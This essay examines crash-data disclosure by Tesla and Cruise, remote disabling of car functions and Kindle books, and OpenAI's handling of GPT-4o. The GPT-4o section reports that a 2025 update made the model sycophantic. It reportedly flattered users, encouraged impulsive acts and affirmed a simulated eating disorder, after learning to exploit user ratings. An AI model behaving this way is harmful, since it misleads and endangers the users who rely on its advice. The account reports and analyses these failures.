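The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data deliberately. They alleged that someone had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, that Tesla had talked the police investigator out of requesting it, and that the company later tried to overwrite the copy in the car's computer. Tesla replied that it had searched diligently where the snapshot should have been and had made a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent one. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

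Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that the evidence did not show Tesla had wilfully withheld data or tried to destroy it. She called its failure negligent and made it pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the snapshot. She was deciding whether Tesla should lose the central issue of the case without a trial, and she described the standard of proof for that penalty as exceptionally high. Her order found that the plaintiffs had not proved a cover-up, but Tesla (2025) claimed in a motion after the trial that the court had found there was none.

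In a separate Florida case, a different judge did find, in an order of 23 October 2025, that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two discovery orders from 2023 (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages, including the reports at issue, four days before the hearing on its conduct. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes the judge's finding to the Benavides case.

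The missing index entries could explain why Tesla's searches failed in 2023 and 2024. They are a weaker explanation for 2019, when the file was a few weeks old and a Tesla lawyer was helping the police word their request. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer also told the jury that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If that is right, some people at the company knew it existed, but this was a lawyer's argument and not a finding by the court.

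Tesla's best argument was Smith's statement to the jury that the company would never have hidden the data, because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. That is a fair reading of the video. But the data also contained the map warning and the car's planned path through the spot where the couple stood, so a company could have had reasons both to produce it and to withhold it.

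Sole custody creates this uncertainty even if Tesla was entirely honest. When only the company can search the servers, a family that hears "we don't have it" can't tell whether the company searched badly or lied. These plaintiffs learned that the data existed because the police had kept the parts, nobody had overwritten the file, and they knew someone who could read it. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't recover the data after a similar crash today.

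### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the compensatory damages against Tesla as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The verdict also included $200 million in punitive damages.

It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the missing data. Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about that data. According to Tesla, the judge ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon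 University who studies self-driving car safety and was not involved in the case, pointed instead to Tesla's marketing and its weak monitoring of drivers.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the net compensatory award, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and records a brief that a business coalition filed the same day.

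The outcome could matter for crash records as well as for damages. Tesla had asked Judge Bloom for a new trial partly on the ground that the jury should not have heard about the data. If courts accept that argument, a manufacturer that fails to produce a record may only have to pay the other side's costs, a small sum in a case worth hundreds of millions, and the jury would not learn why the record arrived late. But a jury angry about a botched search might blame a car for a defect it didn't have.

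### What Cruise showed and what it left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), kept track of its crash data throughout. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later reported that a mapping error had contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

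By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief the authorities. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and answer questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed.

Cruise employees say they discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, where the video played without trouble. But reporters saw a version that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman. The staff who shared that version didn't know about the dragging at first, but once they did, Cruise neither corrected its statement nor released the full video. Its leaders were preoccupied with stories that wrongly blamed their car for the initial collision.

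NHTSA received the full video on the afternoon of 3 October and a written report the same day. The report form asked for details of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account left out the dragging. A further report ten days after the crash did not correct this. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes on automated driving, notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise finally included the dragging in the 30-day report, at GM's urging.

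California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise paused its driving operations nationwide, updated the software and declared a recall in November. Nine people left in December over the company's response, and the chief executive had also left by the time Cruise published its review.

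### Two findings on intent

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out whether its staff had misled regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish intent to deceive them.

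In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the charge of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and send prosecutors annual reports. In return, prosecutors deferred the case, which they can resume if Cruise breaks the agreement during its three-year term.

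The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The law firm concentrated on what employees meant to do in the meetings of 3 October, and their failed attempt to play the full video is decent evidence that they weren't trying to hide it there. The charge, however, concerned the written report. The form asked for a written description of events after the crash, and a video can't replace that. The offence also covers intent to influence an investigation, which is broader than intent to conceal a fact completely, so it could apply to someone who hands over a video but writes a report that steers attention away from its worst few seconds.

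Neither finding came from a trial. The law firm was working for Cruise and GM, relied largely on employees' memories and documents, and did not interview the regulators. Smith points out that the firm's report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. Cruise had to make the admission to get a deal that kept it out of court. On the written report Cruise filed, I think the admission deserves more weight, because the omission can be seen in the document and the people who filed it had the facts.

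The law firm also found gaps in Cruise's records of its own conduct. It could not determine conclusively which video Cruise had shown the DMV. It could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that revealed the dragging.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the financial penalties did, because it stopped the company's driverless business in California. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 over its incomplete crash reports, and the California Public Utilities Commission settled with the company for $112,500.

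### Losing a record and keeping it back

Evidence is lost when nobody can recover it, and withheld when someone has it but others who need it don't. Tesla's automatic unlinking created a risk of loss, and switching on the crashed computer increased that risk. The family was given wrong answers for years, which was a failure to disclose, whatever the reason. Cruise's failure was entirely one of disclosure.

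The choice of remedy depends on this difference. An extra copy protects against loss, and it helps against withholding if someone outside the company can read it. It does little when the regulator already has the video but the company's written account leaves out the main fact, as was the case for NHTSA by the afternoon of 3 October. NHTSA still needed an accurate description from the people who had studied the recording. Such a description serves a similar purpose to a recall notice, which explains to outsiders what a patch is meant to fix.

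### Leaving a copy in the car

The simplest change would be for the car to keep its snapshot after a serious crash until someone outside the company has copied it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman describes a small memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard whose records can go back to the day the owner bought the car. He advises owners to let nobody touch the computer after a major crash and to document who handles the card.

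That advice is sound but difficult to carry out, because the format is proprietary and hard to read, and the wreck may be broken up. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works on such cases, has seen insurers sell damaged cars whose parts ended up all over North America. He tells owners to ask their insurer to put a hold on the car.

Privacy is a problem because years of driving data can reveal where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and the data could pass to whoever buys the wreck. Locking only the minutes around the crash and encrypting them could solve most of this problem. Investigators would still need a way to decrypt the data without relying on the manufacturer's goodwill.

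Keeping a copy of the crash records in the car also does not make them independent of the company when the company owns the car. Cruise could have collected its robotaxi and the data inside it.

### Giving a copy to someone else

A neutral custodian could hold crash files for both private cars and robotaxis, protecting the files from the manufacturer's mistakes and from deliberate deletion. But the files include video of bystanders who never agreed to be recorded, and a central store of such footage would attract thieves and police requests unrelated to the crash. Storing only files from crashes with injuries or deployed airbags, and sealing each file until a court or regulator asks for it, would reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

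A cheaper version would store only a checksum, a short string of characters that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Moore found the Tesla snapshot's checksum in the car's memory. If the car had also sent that string and the time to an outside body, Tesla could not have concluded that no snapshot existed, and the family could have checked that the file Tesla eventually produced was the original. The outside body would hold no video and almost no personal information, but it couldn't restore the file if Tesla had deleted it, so this works best alongside a copy in the car.

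### What the law requires cars to record

Event data recorders, the closest thing cars have to a flight recorder, mostly store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings around a crash. US federal rules don't require cars to have one, but they set standards for those that do and require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule extending the pre-crash recording from five seconds to 20. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to get it. This protects drivers, but it adds a step for people like Angulo, who was hit by someone else's car.

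The EU has required recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Drivers can't switch them off. The regulation bars the recorders from storing information that identifies the owner, and it lets national authorities have the data only for accident research and analysis. This answers the privacy objection more fully than the US approach does, but it makes the recorder less useful to a family trying to prove a claim.

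China has required event data recorders in new passenger cars since 2022. Another national standard, in force since January 2026, requires cars with automated driving systems to carry a recorder for those systems too. International rules that the EU applies to automated lane-keeping also require a record of when the system was in control. Such records suit AI better than a record of speed and brakes, but the rules are aimed at systems that take over the driving, whereas Autopilot legally leaves the driver in charge.

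A conventional recorder would have shown the Benavides jury that the car was going 62 miles an hour and that McGee didn't brake, but not when the car detected the couple or that the map marked the road as restricted. Data from such a recorder tends to support the manufacturer's case that the driver was to blame, because it covers the driver's actions and not what the software detected.

California requires driverless cars to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but in the Cruise crash the software's worst decision came afterward, when the car moved off again with a woman underneath it. A useful rule would extend the recording until the car has stopped for good and someone has attended to the scene, and would include what the system detected and what it decided to do. Such a rule would raise the strongest privacy objection of any recorder rule, because it means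 keeping video of an injured person. Restricting who may watch the footage would be a better response to that objection than leaving the only copy with the company.

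## Switching off functions in cars people own: Tesla's range limits and self-driving bans

Tesla can remove functions from cars people own over the same connection that carries crash data out of them. In May 2019, after a Model S caught fire in Hong Kong, the company sent an update that changed how Model S and Model X batteries charged and managed heat. Tesla said it was acting out of an "abundance of caution" (Thubron, *Tesla agrees to pay $1.5 million in class action battery-throttling lawsuit*).

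Owners of older Model S cars soon noticed that a full charge no longer took them as far. Electrek's *Tesla agrees to pay owners $625 each over battery throttling* mentions losses of 12 to 30 miles, apparently in cars with an 85 kilowatt-hour battery that Tesla discontinued in 2016.

### A battery limit after a fire

The update lowered the maximum voltage to which the battery could charge. A battery's voltage rises as it fills, so charging stopped before the battery was full. According to *Class Action*, an online summary of the lawsuit that followed, the update cut maximum voltage by 10 percent in 1,743 Model S sedans. The law firm Lieff Cabraser, which filed the suit, says the lead plaintiff's range fell from 247 miles to 217. His car was under warranty, but he could not get a replacement battery.

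For most owners the loss was temporary. Green Car Reports describes a 10 percent reduction for about three months and a 7 percent reduction for another seven, with full capacity back in March 2020. HotHardware's *Tesla To Pay Paltry $1.5 Million Settlement* dates the fix to May 2020. The update gradually restored capacity in 1,552 cars, and another 57 owners received new batteries. By those figures, 134 owners had received neither remedy.

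In July 2021 Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle. Each owner would get $625, according to NBC DFW, for a total of about $1.1 million. The rest would cover lawyers' fees and other costs.

Tesla had said in May 2019 that the update would protect the battery and make it last longer. Preventing fires is a stronger reason to limit an owner's car than preventing wear. A battery fire can kill people asleep above the garage, so an owner can't reasonably insist on keeping that risk. Early wear mainly costs money, and some owners would accept that cost in return for the extra range. If the warranty covers a replacement, Tesla pays. A software cap is much cheaper than a new battery, so the company had a financial interest in the limit, whether or not this influenced its decision.

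The lawsuit accused Tesla of using the update to hide battery problems. A charging cap could hide them even if nobody intended it to, because a weak battery that never charges fully may not show the fault that the warranty covers. The best evidence would be charging records from before the update, which Tesla is most likely to have. Tesla settled, so no American court decided whether the accusation was true.

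The cap was still a reasonable first response to an unexplained fire, because Tesla could impose it quickly and lift it later. Tesla did lift it, which suggests either that engineers had learned more about the risk or that the original limit was wider than necessary. But Tesla should have told each owner in advance how many miles of range the car would lose and roughly for how long, and it should have offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit.

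### Paying for a safety measure in Norway

Norwegian owners complained about charging speed as well as range. The Driven's *Tesla told to pay Model S owners in Norway for throttling range* (2021) reports that charging slowed by as much as 75 percent in some cars. More than 30 owners filed complaints, and the first ruling awarded them 136,000 kroner per car after a hearing that Tesla did not attend. Tesla got a retrial by claiming it had been unaware of the problem, and lost again. InsideEVs' *Tesla To Pay $14,000 To Owners In Norway For Charging, Range Drop* puts the second award at $14,000.

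In 2024 the Borgarting Court of Appeal reduced the compensation to 50,000 kroner, about €4,300, for each of four owners. Tesla did not deny slowing the charging but said it had done so to protect battery health and safety, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Appeals court orders Tesla to pay compensation*. The court considered charging speed a central feature of an electric car. electrive's *Tesla has to pay up for throttling the charging speed* (2024) reports that Tesla also had to pay the owners' legal costs of 4.8 million kroner, 24 times the total compensation. Norway's Supreme Court rejected Tesla's appeal in April 2026, and 115 owners will receive 50,000 kroner each, according to 32cars.ru (2026), a small news site about cars.

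The Norwegian award is nearly eight times the American settlement, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the Americans settled over a mostly temporary loss. The Norwegian outcome shows that a manufacturer can have a safety reason for limiting a battery and still owe the owner compensation. That seems right, because if a battery is too dangerous to charge at the speed the buyer paid for, the fault was in the car when Tesla sold it.

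Owners who get nothing for the lost range may look for a way around the limit. A later American lawsuit alleged that further updates had cut the range of Model S and Model X cars by at least 20 percent, and that owners would have to pay outsiders $500 to $750 to reverse them (Fortune, 2023). If such a limit was preventing fires, reversing it would put both the owner and the neighbours at risk again.

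### The bans of April 2026

By 2026 some owners were also paying about €500 for devices that unlocked Full Self-Driving in places where regulators had not approved it. Tesla had been selling the function there for years. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the driver has to supervise it at all times, and that Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because Germany considered the old name misleading.

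In early April, owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey began to report that Tesla had woken their cars remotely, found an FSD hacking device and cut the cars back to basic Autopilot. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* collected these reports. Tesla told owners in a notice that it had disabled "some driver assistance functions" as a precaution after the car detected an unauthorised device. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* prints the full notice, in which Tesla promises a software update after which some features "may be enabled again".

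Other messages were harsher. Tesla told owners by email that they were "100% liable" for any accident while using the devices, and that it could refuse warranty repairs whether or not the devices had caused the damage. In China, owners, including some who had paid for the function, received notices of permanent bans. Teslarati reports that Tesla gave no refunds.

*Tesla remotely disabled the €6,200 FSD feature I had used for months* is an owner's account by Bartosz Hernas. He had bought a 2025 Model Y outright, with the self-driving package for €6,200 before tax. On 8 April, he writes, a remote update marked the package as never purchased. He lost a function that stops the car at red lights and stop signs, which he had used with Autopilot around Europe and regards as fully legal. Two service centres confirmed that the car was under warranty and that the features didn't work, but refused to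 fix them. Tesla's app still listed the package as included. Hernas has since removed the device, and Full Self-Driving has become legal where his car is registered, but he still can't use it.

This is one party's account of a dispute, and Hernas admits using a device to switch on Full Self-Driving where Tesla had not enabled it. He argues that the device only turned on something the car could already do. The same is true of bypassing almost any software lock, and the objection remains that no regulator had approved the function there.

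It is unclear in how many cars Tesla disabled the function. Hernas puts the number of affected owners at about 800. Teslarati mentions a report that over 100,000 owners in China had installed such devices, but many of them may have kept the function.

In South Korea, Full Self-Driving is available only in certain American-built models, so owners of the Chinese-built Model 3 and Model Y can't use it, even though some paid more than $6,000 for it. The transport ministry regards unlocking it as an illegal modification, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (roughly $13,000). Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* reports that Seoul police had identified 80 drivers and confiscated 21 devices by late October 2026. Schock's *Schwarzfahrer: Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* (2026) reports that the police passed the cases to prosecutors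 without arresting anyone, and knew of no accidents caused by the unlocking.

### Amazon's four conditions

Long before this, Amazon had to decide when it could alter what its customers owned. In 2009 it found that it had been selling Kindle copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from a supplier without the rights to them. It deleted the books from customers' devices and refunded the price, which was $3.20 for one buyer. Justin Gawronski, a Michigan high school student, lost the copy of *1984* he was annotating for a summer assignment. Kellogg (2009) reports that his notes survived, but the text they referred to was gone.

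Gawronski and another customer sued Amazon. Parekh's *Amazon Settles Kindle Digital Book Deletion for $150K* lists claims including breach of contract, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's belongings) and conversion (treating someone's belongings as one's own). Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had already called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". Amazon offered to restore the books or pay $30.

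In the settlement, which TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) quotes, Amazon promised not to delete or modify such works remotely on Kindles bought and used in the United States unless one of four conditions held:

- The user consents.
- The user asks for a refund or fails to pay.
- A court or regulator orders the change.
- The change is "reasonably necessary" to protect the consumer, or the operation of the device or its network, for example by removing harmful code.

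Amazon's promise in the settlement was private and set no legal precedent. The plaintiffs never asked the court to certify a class, and the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order of Dismissal* (2009) notes that the settlement did not purport to bind anyone except the named parties. No judge decided whether the deletion had been lawful. EFF, a digital rights group, thought Amazon had probably broken its own terms of service. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* notes that under the licence customers didn't own their Kindle books, though lawyers doubted that it clearly allowed Amazon to delete them.

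Amazon's conditions are still a useful standard. The company had good reason to keep as much freedom as it could, and it thought this short list was all it needed. Someone who bought a car has at least as strong a claim to keep what he paid for as someone who licensed a novel.

### Crootof on enforcement from a distance

Remotely disabling a car, unlike deleting an e-book, could injure someone. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof examines this risk in *The Internet of Torts* (2019). She uses "remote interference" to mean changing a connected device's behavior from a distance, either by sending new software or by ending a service. Her opening example is lenders who disable a car a few days after the borrower misses a payment. In reported cases, parents couldn't take a child to the emergency room, and lenders disabled cars that were idling at an intersection.

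Crootof thinks remote changes can be beneficial, citing a Tesla update that shortened the Model 3's braking distance by 19 feet and, in her view, undoubtedly saved lives. She worries more about self-help, in which a company enforces its own claim without going to court. An agent who repossesses a car in person must not breach the peace, and courts in some states have held that a spoken objection from the owner is enough to stop him. After that, the lender needs the state's help. A lender who disables the car remotely doesn't meet the owner, so it never hears the objection.

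Often the company has also written the rule, decided that the customer broke it, and chosen the penalty, which makes mistakes hard to correct. Crootof mentions a man who said his car was routinely shut down even though his payments were up to date, and who had to start it with a screwdriver to get home.

She argues that American law offers such people little help. Terms of service mention the possibility of remote changes, and this notice blocks trespass and conversion claims like Gawronski's. She proposes that companies should owe both users and bystanders a duty not to interfere remotely in ways that create a foreseeable risk of injury or property damage. The more serious and foreseeable the harm, the more care the company would have to take.

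The standard would also depend on the company's reason. A policy change for the company's own benefit would face a higher standard, and courts might presume strict liability, under which the company pays for harm even if it was careful. A genuine attempt to comply with new regulations, or to benefit users or the public, might face a lower one. Crootof finds the standard harder to set when the user has broken the terms. Someone who alters a device's hardware can expect consequences, but courts should examine the alleged breach closely because the company wrote the terms.

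She also suggests that companies warn users before an interference that might cause harm, state the alleged breach and provide a contact, so that users can dispute it. People need the same opportunity when a developer closes their chatbot accounts. Connecticut already has a similar rule for lenders, who must get the borrower's separate agreement to electronic self-help and give 15 days' notice before using it.

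These were options for courts and legislatures, not existing law. They cover only physical harm, so they would not have helped Gawronski get his book back.

### Was the battery limit necessary?

Tesla presented the 2019 limit as its own precaution, so it could not rely on an order from a regulator. Owners did not meaningfully consent either, even if they chose to install the update, because they didn't know it would reduce their range. Protecting the consumer is the only one of Amazon's conditions left that could justify the limit.

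A fire risk meets this condition for as long as the range limit is reasonably necessary, which it probably was in the first months. Extending battery life does not meet it, because an owner who would rather have the range doesn't need protection from that choice. Crootof's standard leads to much the same result, since it would allow Tesla some leniency for preventing fires but not for saving money on warranty replacements.

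Neither Amazon's conditions nor Crootof's duty would have compensated owners who lost range but were not injured. Amazon's conditions permit a protective change without specifying who pays for it, and Crootof leaves out purely financial losses. The Norwegian appeal court dealt with this kind of loss more directly by treating charging speed as an important feature of the car.

### Blocking, removing and banning

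In April 2026 Tesla did three things that need separate justifications: it blocked a function that regulators had not approved, removed functions that owners could lawfully use, and permanently banned some owners.

Amazon's conditions protect the customer, the device and the network, but not other people, presumably because a book poses no danger to bystanders. To apply to cars, they need to cover bystanders too, as Crootof's duty does. With that addition, the case for blocking the unapproved function is strong. Pedestrians and other drivers have no say in what an owner installs, and they are entitled to expect that someone has checked a driving system against local roads and rules. Tesla didn't have to wait for consent or a court order, though it should only block the function while the car is parked.

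The absence of known accidents in Seoul does little to weaken this case, because eighty drivers are too few to show how often a system causes a rare but serious crash. Tesla also had a commercial motive, which here matched the public interest. Carscoops notes that the crackdown came just before the rumoured date of Dutch approval for the function, and regulators have a reason to refuse approval if a company can't keep its software switched off where it isn't approved.

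Safety can also justify removing lawful functions, but only temporarily. While an unauthorised device is attached, Tesla can't be sure that the rest of the driver assistance works as designed, and it described the devices as a cybersecurity threat. So it was reasonable to switch off related functions until the owner had removed the device and Tesla had checked the software. Tesla announced this kind of precaution in its notice to owners.

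If Hernas's account is accurate, Tesla went beyond this by leaving the functions off after he had removed the device. That can itself be dangerous, because a driver who is used to the car stopping at red lights may brake too late if they don't realize it no longer will. Crootof's proposed duty fits this situation well, because a company that disables something people rely on can foresee that some will keep relying on it. Tesla would need to make sure the driver knew exactly which functions were off, and "some driver assistance functions" is too vague for that.

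A permanent ban is a penalty rather than a precaution, because it continues after the device is removed and even after regulators approve the function. It meets none of Amazon's conditions. Its defenders can argue that it protects other road users by deterring repeat attempts, and that an owner who has defeated one safety control can't be trusted with another. These arguments are somewhat persuasive for an owner whom Tesla catches twice, but a permanent ban seems excessive for a first offence. Inattention has a much better documented link to crashes, yet under Tesla's 2023 American recall, drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings to pay attention lost Autopilot for a week.

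Electrek accuses Tesla of a double standard. Elon Musk regularly shared videos by a driver who, according to Electrek, was evidently using a different unauthorised device to suppress the warnings to pay attention. Electrek considers that arguably more dangerous than unlocking the function in the wrong country. Tesla's past tolerance doesn't oblige it to accept the newer devices, but it weakens the claim that safety requires a lifetime ban.

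### What the owner bought

Tesla also has a contractual defence. It told owners that unauthorised modifications violate its terms of service, and someone who breaks an agreement can't expect the other side to carry on as before. Even Electrek agrees that Tesla had the right to disable the modifications.

Hernas's breach doesn't settle how much Tesla may take from him. He asks whether drivers would accept a manufacturer cutting their engine power because they were once caught speeding. Speeding is at least as dangerous as what he did, yet the state deals with it through published penalties and a right to contest them. Tesla sets its own penalty, which in his case was the loss of a €6,200 package, and he says the company won't answer his questions. A suspension with a stated length, a written reason and someone to appeal to would have been much easier to defend.

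A South Korean ruling helps Tesla on refunds in general but may hurt it over the bans. On 29 October 2026 a Seoul court rejected refund claims from 88 owners who said Full Self-Driving had not delivered what they expected. According to Colliander (2026), in *Domstol*, the court found that the package had never promised driving without human involvement and that Tesla had already delivered some of the functions. The case was not about unlocking devices, but if an owner can't get a refund because he has received part of the package, he has a much better claim once Tesla takes that part away.

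An owner making such a claim has to show what he bought and what Tesla removed. Hernas kept a screenshot of his order. He says the car's configuration now records that he never bought the package, so the update that removed the functions also altered a record of his right to them. Tesla should preserve the old configuration and the log of what it detected, and give the owner a copy of both. An owner flagged by mistake would then have evidence to show a court, and so would someone who buys the car second-hand and finds functions missing. Electrek reports that Tesla has previously removed Autopilot from used cars sold by other dealers.

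If Tesla permanently disables the function for an owner, it should refund the price, less an amount for the time the owner used it. Otherwise, the safety measure also acts as a fine that Tesla keeps.

Tesla may have restored self-driving for some banned owners in late August, but the evidence is thin. *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), by the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, relays a single post on X from 28 August and notes that Tesla had made no public statement. If the post is right, some of the permanent bans lasted less than five months, and other banned owners cannot know what they would have to do to get theirs lifted.

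## Rolling back, rerouting and retiring a chat model: GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI hosts ChatGPT's models itself, so a subscriber owns nothing comparable to a car. The company used its control over GPT-4o in four ways in less than ten months. It rolled back a faulty update in April 2025. In August it removed the model, then restored it for paying customers within days. In September it began sending sensitive messages to other models, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

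GPT-4o launched in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). That was long enough for people to build work routines around it and for some to regard it as a friend.

### The flattering update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described better memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. The updated model was also sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how this can arise in training, when a model learns to exploit quirks in how people rate its answers, making them look better without being better.

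Some of the flattery was merely embarrassing, but the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

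To make an update, OpenAI takes a pre-trained model and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. The model then answers prompts, and OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how heavily it weights them.

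The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launching an update, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talk to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users trying to cause direct harm. Finally, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

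The update did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some staff testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the update.

### The rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

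OpenAI's decision to launch the faulty version was worse than its decisions about how to fix it. The rollback was clearly justified because people were still getting bad advice, the replacement had a record of use, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on the faulty version in three days. Changing the system prompt first was also sensible because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

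OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes in advance, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's later conduct was mixed. On the positive side, in June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because its own automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. But on 10 January 2026 it shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning before it answered, and by mistake did the same in a setting for users who wanted longer reasoning. It did not mention either change in its release notes until 4 February.

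### What outsiders could still examine

Once the rollback was complete, nobody outside OpenAI could query the faulty version. In its two statements, the company did not say whether it had kept a copy or would let anyone else test one.

Outsiders still had the conversations that users had saved or posted. These are useful but skewed, because people post the most ridiculous or alarming answers. Between 24 and 29 April, a user might have reached the old version, the faulty one, the faulty one with a corrected system prompt, or the old one again. A transcript dated Monday 28 April therefore can't be matched to a version unless someone recorded which one produced it.

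Investigators also cannot check OpenAI's explanation of the cause from transcripts. To find out whether the thumbs-up signal was decisive, they would need the model from before and after the update, the reward signals with their weights, and the results of the user trial. The company's account is unusually frank about its mistakes, which is a reason to believe it, but it still comes from the party at fault.

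Researchers can't study the ordinary later versions of GPT-4o either. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to offer the improved model to software developers as a dated snapshot, a version that doesn't change. Wu found in August 2026 that OpenAI had never released one. The most recent snapshot of GPT-4o dates from 20 November 2024, before any of the events discussed here.

OpenAI's account also mentions no attempt to contact people who had used the faulty version. Someone might have quit a job or stopped taking medicine with the model's encouragement, and would learn of the fault only from the news. Car owners get a letter when their car is recalled. OpenAI could similarly have shown a short notice to everyone who had used ChatGPT on those days, asking them to review any personal advice they had received.

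### Removed and restored in August

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. When an account received it, the account lost GPT-4o and seven other models, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Software developers who used the models through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs connect to them, kept their access.

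The protests began within hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, but free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

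OpenAI removed the old models mainly to simplify ChatGPT. The menu of models had become confusing, and GPT-5 was supposed to choose the right one automatically. That was a reasonable aim, but it didn't require removing the old models on the first day. The automatic switching failed for part of that day and made GPT-5 seem much less capable, as Altman admitted in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. Because OpenAI had already removed the old models, users couldn't switch back to them during the failure.

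OpenAI could have argued that it removed GPT-4o for safety, since it had written days before the launch that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But if OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to keep, restoring it to anyone who paid $20 was hard to defend, and without that concern nothing justified removing it overnight. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but that people who already rely on it for such advice can suffer when it changes without warning.

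### A different model for sensitive messages

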